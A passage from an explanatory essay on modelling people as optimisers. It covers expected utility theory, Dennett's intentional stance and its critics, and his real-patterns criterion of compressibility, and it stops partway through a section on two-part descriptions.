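# Modelling humans as optimisers: the intentional stance, utility and probability functions, and real patterns

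## Beliefs, desires and the mathematics of choice

Decision theory studies how a person's choices relate to her beliefs and desires. Its standard form, expected utility theory, models her as an optimiser using two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how confident she is that something is true, and utilities measure how much she wants each possible outcome. She chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Economists use this model to forecast what people will buy and insure, psychologists test it against real choices, and some philosophers use it to explain what it is to act for a reason. They disagree about what the numbers describe. Some think they measure states inside the person that help cause her choices, while others think they only summarise her preferences and correspond to nothing further in her.

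### Explaining people by what they believe and want

Suppose Anna is about to go for a long walk. She expects rain and dislikes getting wet, so anyone who knows this will predict that she takes an umbrella. The prediction depends on her belief and her desire, but also on the usually unstated assumption that she will do what serves her desire if her belief is true. This is a rationality assumption, a supposition about how well a person's choices serve her desires given her beliefs. If Anna had the same belief and desire but picked her actions at random, she would be as likely to leave the umbrella as to take it. Any attribution of beliefs and desires to a person needs a rationality assumption before it yields a prediction.

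Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do from their beliefs, desires and intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example. Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. You infer that he now believes she will be there, and so will stay away. You are assuming that Jay forms sensible beliefs from what he hears and acts sensibly on them. People also infer states of mind from actions. If Anna sets off under a blue sky with an umbrella, a neighbour may conclude that she has heard a bad forecast, or that she dislikes getting wet so much that she takes an umbrella even when the chance of rain is slight.

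Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that people understand and predict one another's behaviour by using a theory of unobservable causes, as scientists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* sets out this view, which is controversial. If it is right, Anna's belief is one of the unobservable causes of her reaching for the umbrella.

### Putting numbers on desire and belief

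Listing a person's beliefs and desires is not enough when a choice depends on how strong they are. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a person who finds a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. If she eats it, she ends up satisfied or dead, and if she leaves it, she stays hungry. If we only label satisfaction good and the other two outcomes bad, eating looks like the better option, because it might end well and leaving the mushroom is sure to end badly. These labels omit how much worse death is than hunger and how sure she is about which mushroom it is.

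Decision theorists usually begin with preference, a ranking of one option above another. Many economists take a preference to lie in a person's choices or her dispositions to choose. On this view, Anna prefers apples to bananas if she would take an apple when she could have either. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement about which option is more desirable, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. If Anna wrongly believes that the banana in front of her is made of wax, her taking the apple does not show that she ranks apples above real bananas, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes. The two views also differ over options that a person has never compared. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines someone who has lived all her life in Germany and has never wondered whether she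 would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming. She has made no judgement, though there may still be a fact about which she would pick if she had to.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much a person wants each of them, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers. The numbers reflect everything that motivates her, from cravings to moral principles, so utility is not the same as self-interest. A parent who would die to save her child assigns a higher utility to the child's survival than to her own. Utility also differs from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which a rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 but a pauper cannot, although the ducats are the same for both.

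A credence is a degree of belief. It runs from 0, when a person is certain that something is false, to 1, when she is certain that it is true. Decision theorists generally hold that a rational person's credences form a probability function, which means that they obey three laws:

- Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
- A proposition that is bound to be true, such as that it will either rain or not rain, has a credence of 1.
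- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

If Anna has a credence of 0.4 in a light shower and 0.2 in a downpour, and considers no other kind of rain, her credence in rain must be 0.6. Her credence in a dry day must then be 0.4, since the two have to add up to 1. The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and 0 to 100 would work as well. Additivity is a stronger requirement, because someone might be 0.4 confident of a shower and 0.2 confident of a downpour but only 0.5 confident of rain. If she also priced bets by her credences, she would sell a £1 bet on rain for 50p, buy £1 bets on a shower and a downpour for 40p and 20p, and lose 10p whatever the weather. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives this argument but warns that real people do not price bets in that way, so the sure loss is at most a symptom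 of a fault in her beliefs.

### The umbrella in numbers

Anna has two possible acts, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The weather has two possible states, rain or no rain, which she can't control. An act and a state together determine the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility assigns her a credence of 0.6 in rain and the following utilities.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
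|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weight on each outcome is the person's credence in the state that would produce it. Write Cr for credence and U for utility, and let act A lead to outcome O₁ in state S₁, to O₂ in S₂, and so on up to Oₙ in Sₙ. Then

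EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If Anna maximises expected utility, she takes the umbrella. "Expected" has a technical meaning here, because if she leaves the umbrella at home the outcome will be worth either 0 or 10, never 4.

If the forecast improves and her credence in rain falls to 0.4, while her desires stay the same, taking the umbrella still scores 5, but leaving it scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she leaves it. Her choice changes at a credence of one half, where both acts score 5. The same arithmetic applies to the mushroom. With utilities of 1 for satisfaction, −1 for hunger and −100 for death, and a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is harmless, eating it scores −19.2 and leaving it scores −1. A person can be fairly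 confident that the mushroom is safe and still have more reason, given her desires, to stay hungry.

A change in Anna's desires can also reverse her choice, even if she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. The encyclopedia entry replaces the utilities 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8, so she still prefers being dry and free to being dry but encumbered, and prefers both to being wet. But with her credence in rain back at 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Being dry but encumbered used to be halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and is now only a third of the way up, so the umbrella is worth carrying only if her credence in rain is above two thirds. The theory therefore needs the relative distances between utilities to be meaningful, as well as their order. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and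 Fahrenheit, so adding 7 to all her utilities or doubling them would not change any of her choices.

This form of the formula applies only when the act makes no difference to how likely each state is, which is a reasonable assumption for umbrellas and weather. When an act affects the states, or is evidence about them, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use.

### Three uses of the theory

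People put this one piece of mathematics to quite different work. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates a descriptive, a normative and an interpretive use.

Used descriptively, the theory is an account of how people actually choose, so evidence can count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices. The entry also distinguishes a more modest, predictive use, in which economists claim only that people's choices match what the formula implies, whatever mental process produces them.

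Used normatively, the theory describes how people should choose, so a failed prediction does not refute it. If Anna has the credence and utilities in the table but leaves the umbrella at home, she may have chosen badly. Thoma adds that a good standard for judging decisions need not be a good method for making them. People who are poor at calculating expected utilities might do better with a rule of thumb, such as taking an umbrella whenever the sky is grey.

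The interpretive use concerns what it is to have beliefs and desires. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by inferring them from her preferences among gambles. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis made this part of a general account of how one could work out another person's mind from her behaviour. On this view, very roughly, to believe that it will rain and want to stay dry is to act in ways that would make sense given that belief and that desire. Maximising expected utility, or something near it, then becomes part of what makes a creature an agent, rather than a habit that agents may or may not have.

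Buchak points out a tension between using expected utility theory to interpret people and using it to correct them. If anyone who fails to maximise expected utility is unintelligible, and ordinary people are intelligible, then ordinary people never fail, and the theory can't be used to correct them. She finds it more promising to interpret a person's preferences as a whole than to interpret each one separately. Suppose someone generally brings an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, but once leaves it at home when she is almost certain that she will get soaked. We would still say that she finds an umbrella only a moderate burden, and treat the one exception as a lapse.

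### What the numbers could stand for

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence with mass. A lump of iron has no number written in it, and its mass can be given as 2 kilograms or 2,000 grams, but that mass is objective and affects how hard the lump is to lift. The 0.6 and the 5 assigned to Anna should likewise stand for something that is not itself a number, and the dispute is over what that something is.

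Realists about credences and utilities hold that these are psychological states, which help to cause Anna's preferences and do not reduce to them. Realists can explain why she took the umbrella by citing how confident she was of rain and how much she minded getting wet. If she left without it one day, they can also say that she failed to do what was best given her own credences and utilities. But they have to accept that there are facts about her credences and utilities beyond the facts about her preferences, and that the functions that best fit her preferences might not be the ones she really has. They also have to say how precise these states are, since few people seem to have a confidence in rain of exactly 0.6 rather than 0.61.

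Constructivists hold that probability and utility functions are only a way of describing coherent preferences. They take encouragement from the representation theorems, which show that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. On this view the functions summarise a long list of preferences, and nothing in Anna has to match them. The drawback is that her utilities no longer cause anything, since saying that taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility for her is another way of saying that she prefers to take it. And if her preferences are incoherent, she has no utility function that she could fail to maximise. As Thoma explains, constructivists therefore often read the advice to maximise expected utility as advice to have coherent preferences. They still have to explain what a preference is. If it is a judgement, Anna's mind contains at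 least a great many comparisons, but if it is a disposition to choose, the functions may summarise only what she does and would do.

Some answers fall in between. On Buchak's account, functionalists hold that utility is psychologically real but consists at least partly in its role in a person's preferences. Buchak calls this view constructivist because it defines utility partly by preference, while Thoma calls such a view realist and reserves "constructivist" for people who treat the functions as mere theoretical constructs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes credence and utility to be whatever quantities behave as the theory describes, much as Newton's laws fix what "mass" and "force" mean. It presents the theory as a model that is meant to isolate simple, robust patterns and can leave out detail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches the question through the practice of prediction,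 particularly the intentional stance, his name for the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

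## Predicting a system by treating it as rational

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explains the intentional stance with the example of a chess-playing computer. A human opponent could predict the computer's next move from its physics (the physical stance), its program (the design stance), or what it would be sensible to play (the intentional stance).

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

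An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. She would have to trace the effects of her typed move through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. Dennett thinks that this would work in principle, but that there would be too many variables for any person to calculate. In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer mainly when something simple has gone wrong, such as a flood or a missing plug. They cannot predict breakdowns from the other two stances, which assume that the machine is working.

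If she takes the design stance, she ignores the physical details and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions for the position on the board. People similarly predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But she has to know the design, and her prediction will fail if the machine malfunctions. According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

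If she takes the intentional stance, she works out the best move for the computer, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information it has about the game, and predicts that it will make that move. She doesn't need to know anything about its program or wiring. Her prediction is riskier, though, because it will fail if the machine breaks down, or if it works as designed but the design is poor. She may also misjudge what information it has, or be too weak a player to find the best move herself. Even so, the method narrows the possibilities. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen that have any merit.

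A person can switch between the stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### From rationality to a prediction

Dennett breaks the intentional stance down into four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
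3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and some cheese at another. If we assume that the mouse believes the cat and the cheese are where it saw them, and that it wants food and safety, we can predict that it will go towards the cheese without having studied how mice behave in mazes.

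The word "ought" in the second and third steps stands for some rules of thumb. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute all the truths that the system's experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. Someone sitting in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but she normally has no reason to, so we do not attribute a belief about it to her. By this rule we attribute slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and we leave out their false beliefs. To attribute a false belief, we need a special story made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks that there is a snake on the next barstool still rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

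We first attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them. A harmful or bizarre desire needs its own explanation. Speech allows much finer attributions, since nobody could work out from a silent diner's movements that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. But Dennett warns that language also makes people state their desires more exactly than they had formed them, as a customer would if a waiter asked how many baked beans he wanted. The same caution applies to numerical attributions. If Anna, the walker with the umbrella, says she is 60 per cent confident of rain, part of that precision may come from having to give a number.

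Attributions of belief and desire also depend on one another. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett thinks we escape this circle by assuming that, in general, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

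That is part of his rationality assumption. We start by supposing that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and we lower our estimate of its rationality when its behaviour gives us reason to. We can't lower it to zero, because we can't predict behaviour from beliefs and desires without assuming some rationality, as in the example of Anna and her umbrella.

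The optimiser model is an exact version of the fourth step. Dennett counts game theory and economics as uses of the intentional stance, and says they predict well to the extent that people are close to optimal players and traders. But he does not think psychology can be based on the stance, because the stance assumes the rationality that psychologists should explain. In his metaphor, a theorist who describes part of the brain as reading a signal takes out a loan of intelligence, and must repay it by showing how something unintelligent could do the reading.

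### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He added that this did not imply that the system really had beliefs or desires. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he made the stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. On this view, believing that it will rain means being a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. We can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

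The intentional stance often lets us predict people and complicated machines when no other practical method would. Dennett uses this to answer the objection that the stance applies to far too many things, such as the lectern in front of him as he speaks. We can correctly predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew it would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

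That reply makes belief look relative to the observer's abilities. Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that we would seem as simple to them as thermostats do to engineers. They could predict everything we did from the motions of our particles, without attributing any beliefs to us. We might then count as believers from our own point of view but not from theirs.

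Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict the movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. He could have placed the order with any number of other movements, and so could another broker, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see that these physically different events are interchangeable, they have missed what Dennett calls a real pattern. (He later explained real patterns in terms of how far a description can be shortened.)

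He adds a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both hear her side of the call. Her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the car braking at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so the human's success would look like magic to a Martian who lacked the intentional stance.

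Dennett admits that the Martian in his story can only hold a contest with the human if he already treats her as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that any being that communicates and makes predictions must take the intentional stance at least towards itself, so the Martians must have the concept of belief even if they fail to apply it to us.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, raise a more damaging problem. A human who sees a rock rolling down a rugged slope, with nothing for it to catch on, can predict that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate each collision in turn would find this prediction as miraculous as the one about the car, although the rock has no beliefs or desires. He would be just as surprised by any prediction that skips the intermediate steps, so his surprise does not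 by itself show that he has overlooked minds. The stockbroker example survives this objection better because it depends on which differences in behaviour matter to the market, and a complete list of particle movements does not by itself identify those differences.

The Martian argument, if it succeeds, shows only that there is a pattern in what people do. Dennett distinguishes this from the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate internal state for each belief and physical processes that mirror the person's reasoning. He thinks the pattern in behaviour is confirmed beyond doubt, while the matching pattern in the brain is a plausible hypothesis that might be false. If he is right, we cannot tell from the success of an optimiser model whether a person's head contains separate quantities for her credences and utilities.

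### The thermostat

A thermostat turns the boiler off when the room reaches the set temperature. We could correctly predict this behaviour by saying that the thermostat believes the room is warm enough and does not want to waste fuel. Many people find this absurd. Dennett accepts the comparison but thinks that the thermostat has beliefs only in a very thin sense. If an engineer connected the same device to a water tank or a train, it would control the water level or the speed, so nothing in its organisation makes its states about heat rather than water.

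He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to put to any other use, until we can hardly avoid saying that its states are about this room and its temperature. On this account, beliefs do not suddenly appear at any point. People are much further along the same scale, with connections to the world so many and varied that in practice almost no other environment could take its place.

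The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees with most of this but wants a rule that excludes the simple thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food and thinks it can get some adds nothing. A different animal might dig when it smells roots, climb when it sees fruit, and chase anything that looks like a rabbit. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, but in each the animal does something likely to get it food in surroundings like those where food is available. Bennett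 says "likely" and "like" so that the explanation also covers mistakes, such as chasing a piece of bark that resembles the animal's usual prey.

The simple thermostat fails this test because one sentence about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. The test also helps us decide which beliefs to attribute. Bennett considers a monkey that gives an alarm call when a leopard is nearby. The monkey may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. The first, more complicated attribution is justified if the monkey calls in a range of situations where its companions could use the information in different ways, and some of them respond in some way other than climbing.

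Bennett thinks that Dennett relies on something like the unity condition without making it part of his theory. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett wrote that a system needs a great deal of internal complexity to be an intentional system "of any interest". Bennett would have him say that it needs this complexity to be a genuine intentional system at all. Unity still comes in degrees, so some animals and machines will be borderline cases. But Bennett's version explains why talk of a thermostat's beliefs seems wrong even to people who accept that such talk lets them predict what the thermostat will do.

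### When the behaviour is right and the inside seems wrong

If being a believer depends on the pattern in behaviour, two systems that would behave alike in every situation must have the same beliefs. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against a closely related view of intelligence. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to some length. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. Its replies would look to the person like those of an intelligent human, although the machine only looks them up. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could be identical in all their actual and potential behaviour while only one of them was intelligent.

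One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the person had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation in which she typed 20 sentences could go in 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different ways, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett points out, though not in answer to Block, that when designers try to give a machine a slightly wider range of behaviour, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A brain is finite and fast, so it must have some compact way of generating what it does. If so, when we can predict a person from the intentional stance across countless new situations, we have good evidence that she is not using a stored list.

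This protects our everyday attributions, but it does not answer Block's claim about what is possible. If the machine could exist in some larger universe, it would match the behaviour of an intelligent speaker, and most people would still deny that it understood anything. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, locates the machine's fault in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its internal processes. Someone could then deny that the machine is intelligent without giving up the behavioural criterion. But they would have to identify some difference in how the machine uses language, and Block's example is meant to rule out any such difference.

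In Christopher Peacocke's example, a distant computer controls a human-looking body by radio, making it walk, talk and react as a person would. Dennett himself mentioned a similar case. He conceded that if we discovered that some "people" were puppets controlled remotely by Martians, it would upset our ordinary views about who has beliefs and who is morally responsible. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), argues that Dennett is not entitled to this concession, because the puppets' behaviour is as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else's. By Dennett's definition, they are therefore believers, whatever is in their heads.

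A defender of Dennett can reply that the body is the wrong system to consider. If someone jammed the radio signal, the body would collapse, so only the body and its controller together behave in a reliably predictable way. If the controllers are Martians, we would predict the puppet better over time by attributing beliefs and desires to them. This is a good answer to the puppet case, but it means that we cannot simply apply the intentional stance to whatever is inside a skin. We first need some causal knowledge to find the system's boundaries. And if the distant computer works from a stored list, the example is just Block's machine with the computer on another planet.

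### People who reason badly

Stich also objects that real people are not rational enough for Dennett's theory. An ideal agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so she never makes a mistake in arithmetic. But we might say that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he miscalculated a setting by hand, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These explanations are natural, and both depend on his failing to draw a conclusion from what he knows. We could not give them if we could attribute only ideally rational beliefs. We would have similar trouble with a man who buys a chocolate bar because he really wants it, even though he knows it will give him a week of painful hives.

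Dennett thinks that when a prediction from the intentional stance fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had different priorities, and only later question her rationality. Stich offers a counterexample in which a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat.

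Dennett had already compared irrational believers to bad chess players. If the average game in a large group of poor players contains three illegal moves that neither side notices, we would still say that they are playing chess and breaking its rules, not playing a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. He argues that people's mistakes likewise do not change what they ought to believe, and that we should not build a permitted amount of error into the concept of belief. To predict the mistakes themselves, we should move to the design or physical stance. The analogy works well for the standard by which we judge people, but Stich's examples concern what people actually believe. The boy has a definite false belief about how much change he owes, and we can predict from it that he will be surprised when a customer complains.

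A second defence is that natural selection should have left creatures with mostly true beliefs and mostly sound ways of reasoning. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that becomes ill after eating one berry might do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless, because eating a poison usually does more harm than avoiding a safe food. A method of reasoning can also be invalid and still give useful results in an animal's usual surroundings.

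In a more flexible answer that Stich quotes, Dennett says that we start with a framework of rational belief and desire and correct it with what we learn about people's mistakes. On this view, the boy wants to give the right change but is poor at subtraction. Stich prefers this to insisting on ideal rationality, but thinks we can drop the ideal altogether. On his account, we attribute beliefs by comparing other people with ourselves. We easily understand mistakes that we might make, but struggle with ones that we can't imagine making. For example, a safety officer has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes, and is watching the light. If he says that evacuation never occurred to him, we look for a hidden motive.

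Stich's account fits everyday practice better, but Dennett's allows that a whole community, including our own, may reason badly. The two may differ little in prediction, since both need information about how people go wrong as well as about what would be rational. That information has to come from evidence, including psychologists' tests of people's choices against decision theory. Dennett also accepts that the stance sometimes gives no clear answer. When someone deceives herself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what she believes, although it is an objective fact that attributing beliefs to her has stopped working.

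### Why goals and beliefs help with prediction at all

McGregor and Chrisley accuse Dennett of arguing in a circle. He defines the intentional stance as treating something as having beliefs, and then explains having beliefs as being predictable from the intentional stance. They try to avoid this by starting with an observer who understands physics but has no concept of belief or desire and asking whether physical evidence alone could lead her to similar concepts.

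In one thought experiment, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball falls through one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A blob one centimetre across starts from the same place on the floor below in every trial and never exceeds a certain speed. In more than 90 per cent of trials, within the same five seconds, it ends up under the chute from which the ball falls. An observer sees only the blob's starting position, final position and maximum speed, and does not know how it works. She wants to predict which side of the floor it will be on after three seconds.

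She can reason backwards from the usual outcome. If the ball is going to fall through the left chute, the blob will probably be under that chute two seconds later, and because its speed is limited, it must already be on the left. She could instead list all the release angles and speeds that lead the blob to the left, but the slope is so rugged that the list would look like arbitrary numbers. Saying that the blob goes where the ball will fall is much simpler. The outcome now serves as a goal in her prediction, although she has not assumed that the blob wants anything.

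McGregor and Chrisley also show that such reasoning can give an observer a minimum for how often the blob follows the release setting, even if the observer knows nothing about the mechanism inside the blob. Suppose half of the settings favour each chute, the ball follows its setting 99 per cent of the time, and the blob matches the ball 90 per cent of the time. The blob can then go against the setting in at most 11 per cent of trials, 10 per cent because it fails to match the ball and 1 per cent because the ball fails to follow the setting. Even if all of these were trials with a left-hand setting, which make up 50 per cent of the total, the blob would still go left in 39 out of every 50 left-hand trials, or 78 per cent.

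So far the observer has needed to attribute only goals to the blob. To see why she might also need to attribute beliefs, suppose the slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum chamber. The ball sets off towards the left chute, the front of the box closes, and a magnetic field then diverts the ball to the right. The field cannot affect the blob until the ball comes out, so the blob should move as it would have without the field. The observer therefore predicts that it will go left, where the ball would normally have fallen. If she relied only on the usual outcome, she would predict that it will go right.

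The observer has now considered both the actual situation and a normal one that would have affected the blob in the same way. She treats the normal situation as what the blob falsely believes, and predicts that the blob will do whatever would achieve its goal if that belief were true. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett had said that a system ought to have the beliefs it would have if it were ideally placed in its environmental niche. McGregor and Chrisley replace the niche with a typical environment, which the observer can identify from past trials.

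McGregor and Chrisley's argument gives a physical reason why goals and beliefs are useful for prediction. It applies when a system's later outcomes are easier to describe than the mechanism that produces them, and when the observer knows what can and cannot affect the system along the way. They present these conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, and do not try to explain why so many living things meet them. They also decline to say whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals. The blob would have to be remarkable, since it somehow gets from the ball's first movements to the chute where the ball will fall, which the observer can't do without an arbitrary list of numbers.

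## What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. The Earth's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical object, but physicists use it to describe real forces well. Dennett then invents his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but useless. He thinks that if we call the first point real and the second bogus, it is because the first helps us describe the world. He leaves aside whether abstract objects exist and asks what would make beliefs as real as centres of gravity. He answers that beliefs belong to a pattern in what people do. He uses pictures made of dots, where anyone can count how long a description is, to explain what makes a pattern real.

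### Compression and randomness

Suppose someone wants to transmit a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. She can send one bit (a 0 or a 1) for each dot, in order. This message, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits whatever the picture looks like. If all the dots are black, she could instead send a short instruction to print 900 black dots. Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits than the full list takes.

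The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if it can't be compressed much, meaning that the shortest program that prints it has about as many bits as the series itself. If a much shorter program can print it, the series has a pattern. Most series are random in this sense. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures made of 900 black or white dots but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, so no code can shorten even one picture in a thousand by more than ten bits.

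Dennett adopts the criterion that a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People may therefore overlook a real pattern. We notice at once that the left half of a picture mirrors the right, but often miss the symmetry if the picture is tilted by a few degrees. Expert chess players remember positions from real games very accurately and random ones much less accurately, while novices find both equally hard to remember. Creatures with different senses or interests could see patterns that already exist but that we can't see.

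Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could describe any picture of 900 dots. Otherwise, someone could name a picture "F" and claim to have compressed it to a single letter. A system with a name for every such picture would need some names 900 bits long, so it would save nothing.

### The bar-code frames

Dennett wrote a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white, starting with black. This makes five black bars with white gaps between them, a pattern he calls "bar code". He printed six versions, frames A to F, with random error rates ranging from 1 to 50 per cent. These errors are noise, the part of the data that a given pattern does not predict. In frame D only about nine dots are wrong, and the bars are obvious. In frame F each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so no trace of the bars remains.

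Dennett describes frame D by giving the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 9.8 bits, because 2 to the power of 9.8 is about 900. Nine exceptions therefore take about 88 bits, far fewer than the 900 bits of the bit map. But with 10 per cent noise there are about 90 exceptions, and listing them takes 883 bits, only 17 fewer than the bit map, before the rule for the bars is included. With 25 per cent noise the list takes more than twice as many bits as the bit map, although anyone who looks at the frame can see the bars.

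A better code takes advantage of the fact that most of the dots are right. In the most compact code possible, an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so common events are cheap and rare ones expensive. In frame D a wrong dot has a probability of 0.01 and takes 6.64 bits, while a correct dot takes only 0.0145. Nine wrong dots and 891 correct ones come to about 73 bits. In general, if a share p of n dots is wrong, the errors take

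n × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))] bits.

The table compares the two codes. Neither column includes the rule for the bars or the noise rate, which a complete message would also have to give.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (about) | Bits in the most compact code | Bits if each wrong dot is listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 88 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 883 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,208 |
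| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 2,915 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,416 |

Dennett writes that a description of frame F in terms of bars would be only trivially longer than the bit map. That is true of the compact code but not of the list of exceptions he uses as his example. For frames A and C, a description in terms of bars is shorter than the bit map in one code but not in the other. This does not refute his criterion, which requires only that some shorter description exist, so a wasteful code can't show that there is no pattern.

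Frame E is harder to settle. The compact code leaves 77 bits for the rule and the noise rate. At eight bits per character, that is about nine characters of ordinary text, too few to state the rule in English, but a language with a short command for drawing stripes might manage it. Whether the bars are a real pattern in frame E therefore depends on the language we choose. We can't pick whichever language gives the shortest message, because someone could always invent one in which a single bit means "print frame E". The choice matters less when there are more data. A frame ten times as large with the same proportion of errors would leave about 770 bits for a rule hardly any longer than before. We can apply Dennett's criterion with confidence when a regularity is strong or the data are plentiful, but not when a weak regularity appears in a small sample. If this carries over to people, we can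 be more confident of a real pattern in an old friend's behaviour than in three choices made by a stranger.

Finding a short description also proves only that there is a pattern; failing to find one does not prove that there is none, because no computer program can work out the shortest description of every series. Even frame F may have a pattern, because Dennett's noise was pseudo-random, generated by a short routine in his computer. Anyone who knew the routine and its starting number could probably describe every dot in frame F in fewer than 900 bits. That pattern would be real by Dennett's criterion, though it would not be bar code.

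### Two-part descriptions

The messages about the bar-code frames are two-part descriptions, made of a model and a list of the model's errors. In Gładziejewski (2025), *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, the total length is

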